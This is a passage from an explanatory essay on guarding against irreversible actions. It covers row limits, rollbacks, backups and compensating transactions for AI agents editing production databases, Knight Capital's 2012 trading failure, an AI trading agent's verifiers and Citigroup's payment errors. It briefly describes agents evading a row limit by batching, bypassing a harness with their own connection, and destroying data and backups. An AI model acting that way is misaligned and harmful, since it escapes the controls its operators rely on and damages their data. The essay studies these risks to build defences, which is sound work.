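    RAISE EXCEPTION 'limit is 50 rows, statement changed %', n;
  END IF;
END $$;
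```

Here the UPDATE runs in production, but its changes are not yet committed. The count comes to 40,000, the exception aborts the transaction, and PostgreSQL discards every change. Unlike the estimate, this count is exact, and it describes the production database at the moment of the change.

A minimum for the number of rows changed is also useful. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) points out that an update whose condition matches no rows returns no error, so the caller has to check the row count to learn that nothing changed.

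The limit doesn't stop an update that changes the wrong 40 accounts. An agent that gets the error message may also split the job into 1,000 updates of 40 rows, all under the limit, so the harness needs to keep a running total for the whole task. PostgreSQL's count also leaves out rows that change as a consequence of the statement. Deleting 40 accounts can also delete thousands of payment records attached to them, and the count would still be 40.

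Until the rollback, the UPDATE holds locks on 40,000 rows, so other changes to those accounts have to wait, and PostgreSQL must later clear away the discarded row versions. The harness must be the agent's only way into the database, because an agent that can open its own connection can send the bare UPDATE.

The company can put the whole block in a file that a colleague approves before an automated system runs it, as programmers do with changes to code. The agent then needs no write access to production, because the automated system holds the credential. A reviewer can raise issues that a row count doesn't show, such as whether the company may close an account during a fraud inquiry. But a reviewer can easily overlook an OR, and the file doesn't show how many accounts have a zero balance, so the reviewer should also see the count from the rehearsal. Review can take hours, which is acceptable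 for a one-off closure of accounts but not for an update that runs every minute.

### Checks that go out of date

Suppose the agent corrects its condition and at 10:00 retrieves a list of the 40 dormant accounts, which an employee approves. At 10:04 the owner of one account logs in and deposits $300. At 10:05 the agent closes the 40 accounts by number, including hers. The list was correct at 10:00 but out of date when the agent acted on it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The row limit doesn't prevent it, because the count is still 40.

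The remedy is to repeat the condition in the statement that makes the change:

```sql
UPDATE accounts
SET status = 'closed'
WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM approved_closures)
  AND last_login < '2021-01-01' AND balance = 0;
```

PostgreSQL checks the condition against the current version of each row before changing it, so the statement closes 39 accounts and leaves the returning customer's account open.

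At PostgreSQL's default isolation level, the customer's deposit can commit between the earlier check and the UPDATE, even if the agent puts both between BEGIN and COMMIT. If the check has to be a separate statement, the transaction can use SELECT ... FOR UPDATE to lock the rows as it reads them. Alternatively, it can run at the SERIALIZABLE level, where PostgreSQL aborts a transaction if the combined result might differ from running the transactions one after another.

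Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested these methods on PostgreSQL with 16 kinds of operation. A second program changed the data between the check and the write. With a separate check beforehand, 45.5 per cent of trials ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. Five of the eleven test conditions, also 45.5 per cent, involved a harmful change, so the early check seems to have failed in every trial where the change was harmful. When the condition was inside the write, none of 3,520 trials was unsafe. The trials did not measure how often such collisions happen in ordinary use.

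A simpler method gives each row a version number and refuses the write if the number has changed since the agent read the row. It was just as safe in this test, but it blocked 80 per cent of the writes that coincided with a harmless change, such as an update to an audit field, while the condition inside the write blocked none.

The version method is also safer when the harness, rather than the model, keeps the version number. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models often miscopied it and the wrong number sometimes matched that of the changed row. When the harness kept the number, no decisions led to unsafe writes. These checks are fast enough to use, with a median write time of 0.19 milliseconds with the condition inside the write and 0.68 milliseconds at the SERIALIZABLE level.

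A condition checks only what somebody wrote into it. The team also tried five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, and the conditions stopped none of them. In the dormant accounts example, a customer who phoned that morning to keep her account open would still lose it unless an employee had recorded the call in a column that the statement checks.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) suggests merging a vulnerable check and the action that follows it into one tool, so that the model does no reasoning between them. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that combining this with two other defences reduced the share of runs with this kind of flaw from 12 to 8 per cent on a set of 66 tasks. A merged tool shortens the gap, but if it still sends the check and the write to the database separately, another program can change the data between them.

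### Recovering the old values

Suppose the original statement ran at 14:02 without any of these checks and overwrote the old status of 40,000 accounts. Some had been "frozen" because of suspected fraud, so an employee who set every account back to "active" would unfreeze those too.

Delayed deletion keeps the old values for a while. The agent's statement could set a closing date one week ahead, and a nightly program would close the accounts that were due. Until then, one UPDATE that clears the dates cancels the closures. A daily report of pending closures would show 40,000 instead of an expected 40, but this helps only if someone reads it. The delay must also cover every route to the data, which Railway's did not. Delayed deletion takes extra storage and conflicts with any customer's request to have their data erased at once.

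Some databases have a similar safeguard built in. Apache Cassandra saves a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, agents with default settings caused no permanent loss of protected rows in 432 trials on Cassandra, compared with losses in 15 per cent of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The gap overstates the danger, because in more than half of the trials with losses, across all the systems, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of one table. The experimenters had also purged a log that MySQL keeps by default and that might have helped to rebuild the data. Cassandra's snapshots wouldn't help with the faulty UPDATE, because it neither drops nor empties a table.

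Point-in-time restore can recover the old statuses from 14:01. To keep what customers have done since, administrators can restore to a second server, copy the old accounts table across as `accounts_1401`, and repair only the damaged column:

```sql
UPDATE accounts AS a
SET status = b.status
FROM accounts_1401 AS b
WHERE a.id = b.id
  AND a.status = 'closed' AND b.status <> 'closed'
  AND NOT (b.last_login < '2021-01-01' AND b.balance = 0);
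```

The last line leaves the 40 dormant accounts closed. The repair would wrongly reopen any account whose owner had closed it at 15:00, so someone has to check for such accounts before running it. It also changes at least 39,960 rows, so the 50-row limit would block it until a person lifted the limit.

Restoring from backup can undo any committed mistake in the data, provided someone notices before the company discards the old backups. The company pays for the storage and for hours of administrators' time. Kaya and colleagues also tested restoration without a language model, by running scripts of 22 typical mistakes on four relational databases and then restoring each database from the smallest backup its vendor recommends. This recovered every protected row. On MySQL and MariaDB, however, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived, because the backup covered only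 the application's databases and not the system's list of users.

PocketOS's backups were within the agent's reach. The company can prevent this by keeping backups in a separate account and storing that account's credential only where the agent cannot read it.

### Emails, payouts and compensating actions

Suppose the company's software responds to each closure by emailing the customer and paying any remaining balance into their bank account. The faulty statement closes 160 accounts that still contain money, because 200 had no recent login and only 40 of those had a zero balance. If a trigger contacts the email service and the bank during the transaction, and the row limit then causes a rollback, the accounts are open again but 40,000 emails and 160 payouts have gone out. The rollback undoes only the database changes, as with the invoice marked unpaid after the bank had paid it.

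Developers can avoid this by delaying such effects until after the commit. In a transactional outbox, the trigger only writes "email this customer" as a row in another table, within the same transaction. A separate program reads that table after the commit and sends the messages. A rollback removes the 40,000 email requests along with the closures. *Atomix* (2026) extends the idea to tools other than databases, so that an agent's emails or physical actions also wait. But the agent then can't react to a bank's answer before it commits, because the request hasn't been sent to the bank yet.

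Once a change has taken effect outside the database, the company can only offset it with a new action, called a compensating action. For example, it can reopen an account, send an apology, or ask a customer to return a payout. The idea goes back to sagas, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987 for jobs too long for a single transaction. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga divides the job into small transactions and pairs each with one that undoes its effects. If a later transaction fails, the program runs the compensating transactions in reverse order.

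Not everything has a compensating action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. Reopening a closed account probably counts as full compensation if the customer hasn't noticed the closure. A payout is partially compensable at best, since the customer may have spent the money. An email that reveals a private balance to the wrong person can't be usefully compensated.

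*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of a general undo for agents, with two versions for databases. In the first, the system holds the transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees that the change can be undone but slows other users down. In the second, the system commits at once and relies on a reverse command written by the language model. Other users can carry on, but the reverse command may be wrong, like the one that sets every closed account to "active".

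Later systems have the same weakness if they leave compensation to a model. SagaLLM, a 2025 system, has a language model find the compensating action for each step and fill in its details. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* argues that the model can invent the action or the details. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

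### Databases designed for agents

Berkeley researchers Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* that databases themselves should change, because agents try things out far more than people do. At Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches as human users and rolled back 50 times as often. In one of the team's experiments, OpenAI's o3 model averaged 12.7 queries per attempt on 22 tasks that each combined data from two databases. The average fell to 10.4 when the prompt included a hint, such as which column held the relevant information.

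The paper proposes a database that gives agents such hints unprompted and returns a cost estimate before running an expensive query, so that the agent can reconsider. For changes, it proposes low-overhead branches of the database, so that an agent could try thousands of alternatives and the system would keep only one. The main aim is efficiency, but an early estimate that a statement would involve 40,000 rows would also serve as a warning. The design is still a proposal, and both case studies involved questions about data, so they don't show that agents would make fewer harmful changes.

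Bauplan, which sells a data platform, has built something closer to a safety control. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes the system, in which every run takes place on a branch of the production data. The data's owner writes a function, called a verifier, that checks the finished branch, and the branch can be merged only if it passes. For the dormant accounts, the verifier could reject any branch with more than 50 new closures. The owner can also deny the agent permission to merge, so that a person has to do it.

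To demonstrate this, the vendor deliberately broke a data pipeline with two incompatible software packages and asked agents to repair it. Some models succeeded and others, such as GPT-5-mini, failed, but the failures did not damage the production data. The vendor did not report how many trials it ran. Its claim that agents cannot damage production data is also too strong, because a verifier that checks only the number of closures would merge 40 wrong ones. The vendor adds that people can always revert to an earlier version, which is true of the tables but not of emails sent in the meantime.

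Branching doesn't yet work at the scale the Berkeley group has in mind. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of five kinds of agent work on six set-ups. No set-up completed all five within the limit of two hours each. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch, while reads on Dolt became between 5 and 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Neon completed 3 per cent of a search that needed 1,000 steps, and Dolt's PostgreSQL-compatible version completed 17 per cent. These results matter little for the dormant accounts, because a rehearsal there needs only one branch.

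For a single change, a more relevant problem is that a database branch leaves out everything else the agent is using. *Agentic Data Environments* gives the example of an agent working through a Python program, which keeps outdated information about the tables in its memory if only the database is branched. The paper therefore proposes branching files and running programs together with the database, and describes a prototype that saves a gigabyte of files and memory in 1.46 seconds. For outside services such as a bank, it can only suggest that they offer versions of their own or that developers simulate them.

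*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The system makes the agent's changes in a private copy of the files and holds messages in an outbox. When the task ends, the system checks the changes and messages together, then commits or discards them all. One rule aborts a task that would delete more than a set number of items. It works like the row limit but counts deletions across all the task's tool calls, so an agent could not avoid it by deleting items in small batches.

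The researchers tested *Cordon* on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products prevented it in 14, and *Cordon* prevented it in all 45. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk their rules address, so a perfect score was likely. On two sets of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with *Cordon* as without it, which suggests few false refusals. When a user approved every request, the average risky workflow took 31 seconds instead of 26.

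Most of *Cordon*'s tests involve files rather than a large shared database, where thousands of customers would be changing the same rows during the agent's task. *Cordon* covers only tools whose effects it can observe. It can't undo a message or payment after releasing it, so it keeps a record for whoever has to compensate for it.

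## Limits on trades at Knight Capital and in a 2026 trading agent

An executed stock trade is like a settled payment, in that the broker can't undo it alone. Exchanges have rules for cancelling clearly erroneous trades, but otherwise the broker has to close an unwanted position at whatever price the market offers. Brokers therefore depend heavily on limits that their software applies before an order reaches an exchange.

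Knight Capital, an American broker, lost over $460 million after a fault on 1 August 2012 because it lacked adequate limits at the last point before orders reached the market. The fault was in conventional software running code that the firm had written years earlier, and no AI agent was involved. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent whose limits draw on the rule that Knight broke.

### The missed server

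The facts about Knight come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled a case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's program SMARS took in customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders, which it sent to exchanges. SMARS had a function called Power Peg. While Power Peg ran, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders when the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, and the counter no longer stopped Power Peg's child orders. Knight did not test whether Power Peg still worked after the move.

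In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August and would handle small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the code in stages on SMARS's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation.

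On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced millions of child orders and over 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74 it was short by $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent, so other investors also traded at the wrong price.

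Knight's staff had an early warning. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Other orders, placed for trading before the 9:30 market open, triggered these emails. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and new parent orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too.

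### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010, and most of it applied to Knight from July 2011. The rule covers market access, which is a broker's ability to trade directly on an exchange or similar venue. The SEC's guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*, explains that the rule effectively ended "naked" access, in which some brokers had let customers send orders under the broker's name with no checks at all.

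The text of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires financial controls "reasonably designed" to reject an order if it:

- would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total set in advance (a credit threshold for customers and a capital threshold for the broker's own trading)
- has an unreasonable price or size, either alone or together with other orders over a short period
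- appears to duplicate another order.

A price check can catch errors that a limit on value would miss. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, gives the example of a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2.00 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a value limit can't distinguish them, but comparing the price with the current market quote reveals the error.

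Accidental duplicates are harder to identify because a customer may send the same order twice on purpose. Several firms raised this objection before the SEC adopted the rule. The SEC kept the requirement but let brokers set the parameters, taking into account each customer's usual trading.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial checks, so a customer cannot loosen them. The checks must also run before an order enters the market. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) rejects systems that let an order through and immediately send a cancellation, because the order might execute first. After a threshold has blocked an order, the broker may raise the threshold for a good reason, which it must document.

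Such a threshold is a hard limit for the customer, so whoever submits the order can't override it. A soft warning is weaker because the person submitting the order can dismiss it, as Citigroup's 2022 trading error showed.

The rule contains no dollar amounts. Each broker chooses its own thresholds and must be able to justify them. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, was still finding firms with unreasonable thresholds or no record of why they had chosen them.

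### Why the total matters more than the single order

To explain the rule, the SEC imagined a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. One order is worth only $6,000, but if nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Suppose the broker blocks any order above $10,000. The limit never applies, because every order is below it. Now suppose the broker also has a cumulative limit of $1 million, which counts the value of all orders so far:

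| Limits in force | Orders sent in two minutes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per order | 120,000 | $720 million |
| $10,000 per order and $1 million in total | 166 | $996,000 |

The 167th order would take the total to $1,002,000, so the software rejects it about a sixth of a second after the fault began, faster than a person watching a screen could react.

If a broker's cumulative limit counts completed trades instead of orders, and trade reports arrive a second late, another 1,000 orders worth $6 million can go out before the block takes effect. The SEC therefore tells brokers to count orders as they enter them. Because some strategies place many orders that rarely execute, the SEC lets brokers count these orders at a discount, provided they keep checking the model they use to set the discount.

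Offsetting purchases against sales can also make a limit useless. Knight's unwanted holdings and short positions totalled $6.65 billion, but the difference between them was only $350 million. A limit on the difference would have left out about 95 per cent of that total.

A broker that sends a customer's orders to several exchanges must not let the check at each exchange allow the customer's full limit. In the SEC's example, a customer has a total limit of $1 million across five exchanges. The broker may set a limit of $200,000 at each, but then can't raise one limit even if the customer has used little of another.

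Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, so an ordinary size limit on each order would probably have caught nothing. Knight had a price limit that kept each order within 9.5 per cent of the market quote. It didn't apply to the 212 parent orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened and intended them for the opening auction.

Knight had a form of cumulative limit, a $2 million cap on the 33 Account, the internal account where the unwanted trades collected. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed this limit in about one second. But Knight had not connected the limit to any software that could block orders. Staff were supposed to watch positions on a tool called PMON, which did not display the limits or raise alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

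### The breaches the SEC found

The SEC found that Knight had broken most parts of the rule:

- It had no adequate check for erroneous orders just before they left SMARS, such as a comparison between the orders entering and leaving the program.
- It had no capital threshold for the whole firm that automatically stopped orders.
- It lacked adequate procedures for installing code, dealing with unused code and responding to incidents, and its written description of its controls was incomplete.
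- Its regular reviews of those controls were inadequate.
- Its chief executive had certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, when the rule required him to certify that its controls complied.

Knight also broke rules on short sales, because it had not labelled the accidental ones correctly or arranged to borrow the shares. It paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

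Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, so the review could not reveal a missing control. In October 2011, another Knight system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm made changes to prevent that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for a different reason.

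The SEC's order also describes simpler remedies than a new limit. A second technician could have noticed the missed server, and someone assigned to read the error emails could have found the fault before trading began. A cumulative limit would have helped even if both checks had failed, because it does not depend on anyone knowing why the orders are wrong.

### Agents with brokerage accounts

Brokers have begun to let customers' AI agents trade. Robinhood introduced agent accounts in July 2026, and at least 50,000 of its roughly 14 million active users showed interest within a month, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*. Customers can limit how much money an agent can access and disconnect it at any time. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* sorts such products by whether the agent can only read an account, needs a person to approve each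 order, or trades by itself within set bounds. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of the US House of Representatives, asked the SEC for its views on brokers' responsibilities when agents trade.

The Market Access Rule covers computer-generated orders, so an American broker has to apply the rule's checks to an agent's orders. But the thresholds in those checks mainly protect the broker and the market. An agent that slowly loses the $5,000 in a customer's account on poor trades may never come near a threshold. An agent's owner who wants protection from such losses has to set up further checks.

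### The AllPath agent and its three verifiers

AllPath is a personal trading agent whose only operator is the preprint's first author. It has run since August 2026, and the reported data cover about seven and a half weeks, ending on 2 October. Its main account is a paper account, where a broker simulates trades at live market prices with no real money. In a later nightly report, about ten shares of the chipmaker Micron, bought for roughly $10,400, made up 10 per cent of the account, which suggests a simulated balance of around $100,000. A second account mirrors the operator's real holdings. The agent can't trade there, but the operator can carry out approved decisions by hand, so its advice could still affect real money.

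Each strategy is a file containing a thesis (the reason for holding a stock) and rules. In an example that comes with the software, one rule buys $8,000 of Nvidia shares if the price is below $205 and the account holds none. Another sells all the shares if the price falls below $170. Ordinary code compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes. When a rule's conditions are met, it trades at once or requests the operator's approval, depending on the strategy's settings. Language models talk with the operator and analyse some events. Each night, they also review the day and propose changes to the strategies.

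Zhang assigns the job of checking these actions to three kinds of verifier: code, the agent itself and the human operator.

Code checks any rule that can be written as a comparison. Every order must pass a gate that caps the order's value and the number of trades per day, which together limit the daily total. For example, hypothetical caps of $8,000 per order and ten trades a day would limit the agent to $80,000 a day, though it could trade that much again the next day. For options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price, the gate also caps total exposure as a fraction of the account. The agent cannot change any of these caps.

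The nightly proposals pass a different gate, which checks three things:

1. The strategy file must be identical, byte for byte, to the version from which the agent worked. This prevents the out-of-date approvals that can also affect database changes.
2. The proposal must have a higher version number than the current file.
3. It may change only the thesis and the rules. The agent cannot switch a strategy from "ask the operator" to "trade automatically", or turn its monitoring off.

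The agent checks its own work in the nightly review. By default it has twelve rounds of tool use, and none of its tools can place an order or approve a proposal. It starts from a briefing of the day's actual trades and prices, prepared by ordinary code. The operator can replay every tool call afterwards.

**The human** judges whether a trade or a change of strategy makes sense. Some requests arrive as a notification with an approval link. Each link works for one decision and expires after 24 hours or after its first use, even if the order then fails. Someone who intercepted a notification could therefore approve at most one proposal. When the operator's chat agent redrafts a proposed change, the system cancels the older draft's link, as it did for three drafts on 8 September.

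The approval page recalculates its information each time it opens. On a demonstration page, a rule has triggered an order to buy $2,000 of shares in the chipmaker AMD when the price was $154.62. By the time the operator looks, the price is $164.15, and the page shows the 6.2 per cent rise. Without that figure, the operator might approve a "buy the dip" order after the dip had ended.

### With and without human approval

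At first, Zhang held every nightly proposal for the operator. From the evening of 27 August, proposals that passed the code's checks took effect immediately.

| Nightly proposals | Human-gated, 11–27 August | Autonomous, 27 August–2 October |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 6 | 56 |
| Took effect | 4 | 56 |
| Operator refused beforehand | 2 | not asked |
| Code rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Time to a decision | median 8.8 hours, longest 80.7 | about two minutes |

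The two refused proposals had passed every check in code. In both, chip stocks had risen too far for the agent's planned purchases at lower prices to happen, so it wanted to buy more near the current price. Its written argument was coherent. The operator preferred to wait because he believed that the chip industry moves in cycles and that prices would come back down. Zhang does not report whether the purchases would have made money, so the refusals show that the operator and the agent disagreed, but not necessarily that the agent was wrong.

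One of the four approved proposals fixed a broken limit. The Nvidia strategy was supposed to stop adding shares once they reached 12 per cent of the account. Its rules gave the cap as 12, but the software measured the proportion as a fraction, with the whole account equal to 1, so the cap could never apply. Like the $2 million limit at Knight, it was written down but did not restrict trading. The agent found the mistake in a nightly review and proposed caps of 0.16 and 0.2.

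The agent could therefore propose changes to some limits, namely the proportions in a strategy's rules, but it couldn't change the caps in the order gate. One of the two refused proposals would have raised those proportions. Under the autonomous policy, the same proposal would have taken effect without the operator's consent.

The operator kept supervising the agent during the autonomous period. The agent added 19 rules on its own, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Zhang notes that the 11 were not necessarily all mistakes, since the operator may have reorganised a strategy for other reasons. But any that were mistakes could have triggered trades for a week or more before the operator removed them.

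In this period, a circuit breaker was supposed to protect the account by requiring approval for proposals again if the account's value fell too far below its peak. The requirement would last until the operator reset the breaker, but the breaker would not have stopped trading by itself. It never tripped, so the deployment provides no evidence of how well it works.

### Failures that passed every gate

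Zhang lists 20 faults. Thirteen were found in reviews before the code went live, six appeared in live operation, and the last entry is a design decision. One of the faults found in review would have let the system execute an order twice. Another would have let an old proposal silently undo a tighter stop-loss, the rule that sells a falling stock.

The code handled some of the live faults. It rejected an invalid price from a data feed, and when it could not read a model's analysis of an event, it asked the operator instead of trading. Its checks did not catch three others, which the operator found by hand:

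- All four live strategies spent days marked as drafts, a status that the monitoring code ignores. Their stop-losses were off, while every page displayed them as normal.
- The system displayed the time when it had submitted an order as the time of the trade. The operator misunderstood the account's position for 17 hours.
- The broker's server returned a success code without an order number, and AllPath recorded the order as submitted. This used up five rules that could fire only once, on trades that never happened.

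A limit on order size couldn't have caught any of these. In the first and third cases the danger was a trade that did not take place, so there was no order to check. Zhang's remedies were a permanent "not monitored" label, separate labels for submission and trade times, and a rule that a reply without an order number counts as an error.

### What one deployment can show

The preprint is useful evidence that these failures can occur and that a person can find some of them, and Zhang claims little more than that. It analyses the judgement of an operator who is also its first author, and he explained his two refusals from memory some weeks later. No real money was at risk in the paper account. The two policies ran one after the other in different markets, and Zhang does not claim that either is safer.

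The code rejected no proposals, which is also hard to interpret. The system checks a proposal once when the agent submits it and again before it takes effect, and the count of rejections may omit proposals that failed the first check. In the autonomous period, a file had only about two minutes to change between the proposal and the second check, so the test for outdated files had little chance to reject a proposal. Nobody tested the gates by planting bad proposals, as researchers do in experiments that measure missed errors.

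The operator's chat agent also proposed changes, which needed human approval throughout. The operator approved 53 of the 57 changes it proposed in the autonomous period and refused one. These proposals came out of his own conversations with the agent, and he had probably asked for many of them, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean he reviewed them carelessly.

### Bad trades within the limits

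A cumulative limit would have suited Knight's failure well, because each child order might have been reasonable alone and the mistake was to send millions of them. A program can enforce such a limit by counting orders, without understanding why anyone placed them.

The AllPath operator's two refusals concerned the reason for a trade. Suppose the agent proposes to buy $8,000 of Nvidia shares at $204 because it expects higher sales of data centre chips, and on another day proposes the same purchase because it has misread a news report. Any limit on the stock, price or amount must allow both purchases or block both. Lowering the cap to $4,000 would halve both the possible loss on the mistaken purchase and the gain on the sound one.

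A limit can still cap the loss from bad judgement. If AllPath buys shares with $8,000 of its own cash, it can lose $8,000 at most. If it buys at $204, the stop-loss at $170 should reduce the maximum loss to about $1,330, but the price may fall further before the code next checks it. A short sale has no maximum loss because the share price can keep rising, so a cap on the size of Knight's short positions would not have capped the loss on them.

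Strict limits can also prevent a person or an agent from reducing risk. AllPath's value caps never block closing an option position, because that could prevent the operator from getting out of a losing one. Knight would have needed a similar exception to sell $3.5 billion of unwanted shares. The 50-row limit on database changes also had to be lifted for the repair.

AllPath relies on its operator to tell a sound reason from a bad one, which delays trades. After some trades went through at worse prices than intended, the agent noted that approval took between about 20 minutes and two hours. In one case, a rule to sell Micron shares above $1,050 was triggered, but the shares sold for $1,038 after the operator approved the sale.

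## Human approval at Citigroup, 2020 and 2022

AllPath relies on people to catch mistakes before they take effect, as banks have long done. Two errors at Citigroup show how easily people can approve something they did not intend.

### Maker-checker

Under the maker-checker rule, the person who enters a transaction may not approve it. The maker enters the payee, account and amount. The payment is then held until a second employee, the checker, compares it with the original instruction and releases it.

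The rule guards against fraud, because a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice to pay himself. It also guards against mistakes. If a checker overlooks one wrong payment in ten, adding an approver who also overlooks one in ten reduces the share missed to one in 100, provided their mistakes are unrelated.

Citibank, Citigroup's banking business, used this stricter version, which it called "six-eye" approval, for the payment described next. A maker entered the payment, a checker verified it, and a senior manager gave final approval.

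### The Revlon payment

The facts come from *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, which repeats them almost word for word from Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 trial opinion. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan that a group of lenders had made to Revlon, a cosmetics company. In August 2020, some lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for part of a new one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest accrued so far, about $7.8 million. The outstanding principal, about $894 million, was not due for another three years.

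In Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, the easiest and perhaps only way to do this was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, a payment of about $900 million. Staff then had to divert the principal, which was nearly all of that amount, to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money inside the bank.

By default, Flexcube sent payments out of the bank. To keep the principal inside, the maker had to set three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal", to the wash account. He set only "principal". Citibank's manual required all three, but the maker, checker and approver all believed that one was enough.

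The checker and the approver therefore did not notice the mistake. The checker's email requesting final approval said that the principal was going to the wash account, and the approver agreed. When the checker released the transaction, Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but not how much, and he chose to continue. A correct payment would have produced the same warning because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

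When reviewers share a belief like this, the estimate of one in 100 is too low. Suppose one wrong payment in 20 comes from a misunderstanding that both reviewers share, and they always miss those payments. Together they would then miss about six wrong payments in 100. Adding a third reviewer with the same training would reduce that only to about five.

An on-screen total of the money about to leave the bank would have had a much better chance of stopping the payment. So would a deterministic check comparing that total with the money Revlon had just sent to cover the interest, because the total was more than 100 times larger.

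### Reconciliation and the fight over the money

Citibank discovered the next day, through reconciliation, that the principal had left the bank when it should have stayed. Reconciliation worked where three people's approval had failed because comparing two sets of records didn't require anyone to understand Flexcube's fields.

By then the transfers had gone through, and Citibank could only ask for the money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Investment managers acting for other lenders refused to return more than $500 million.

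The managers relied on New York's discharge-for-value rule. Broadly, a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a genuine debt may keep it if they had no notice of the mistake. The transfers matched what Revlon owed "to the penny", according to Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*. In February 2021 Furman ruled for the managers. He thought it would have been close to irrational for them to believe that a bank as sophisticated as Citibank had sent almost $1 billion by accident.

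The appeal court overturned this in September 2022 because the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment and the managers had notice of the mistake. The loan agreement required Revlon to announce any early repayment, and it had not announced one. The loan was trading at 20 to 30 per cent of its face value because investors believed Revlon was deeply insolvent. All but one of the managers who were refusing to return the money had just authorised a lawsuit alleging that Revlon was insolvent.

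Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reported in December 2022 that Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders. The managers would have had a much stronger case for keeping the money if the loan had been due on the day of the transfer.

### A $444 billion basket

In Citigroup's second error, a trader dismissed warnings about their own order. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority each described the error in a *Final Notice* (2024) fining Citigroup's London brokerage.

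On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order-entry program, PTE, let traders enter a basket's size either in dollars or in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so PTE created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked the field that normally shows the basket's total value. Its price feed was down, so PTE multiplied 58 million by a default price of −1. The result, −58 million, looked just like a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

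PTE had hard limits and, at lower thresholds, soft warnings that the trader could dismiss. The basket produced 711 messages in one pop-up window, which showed only 18 without scrolling. By the PRA's count, 65 of the 711 messages reported hard limits, which leaves 646 soft warnings.

One of those warnings applied to any basket worth more than $100 million in total. It was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price data, its message said only that the total "cannot be found". The window had two buttons, one to cancel the basket and one to override the soft warnings. The trader clicked the override button without reading the whole list and dismissed all 646 soft warnings.

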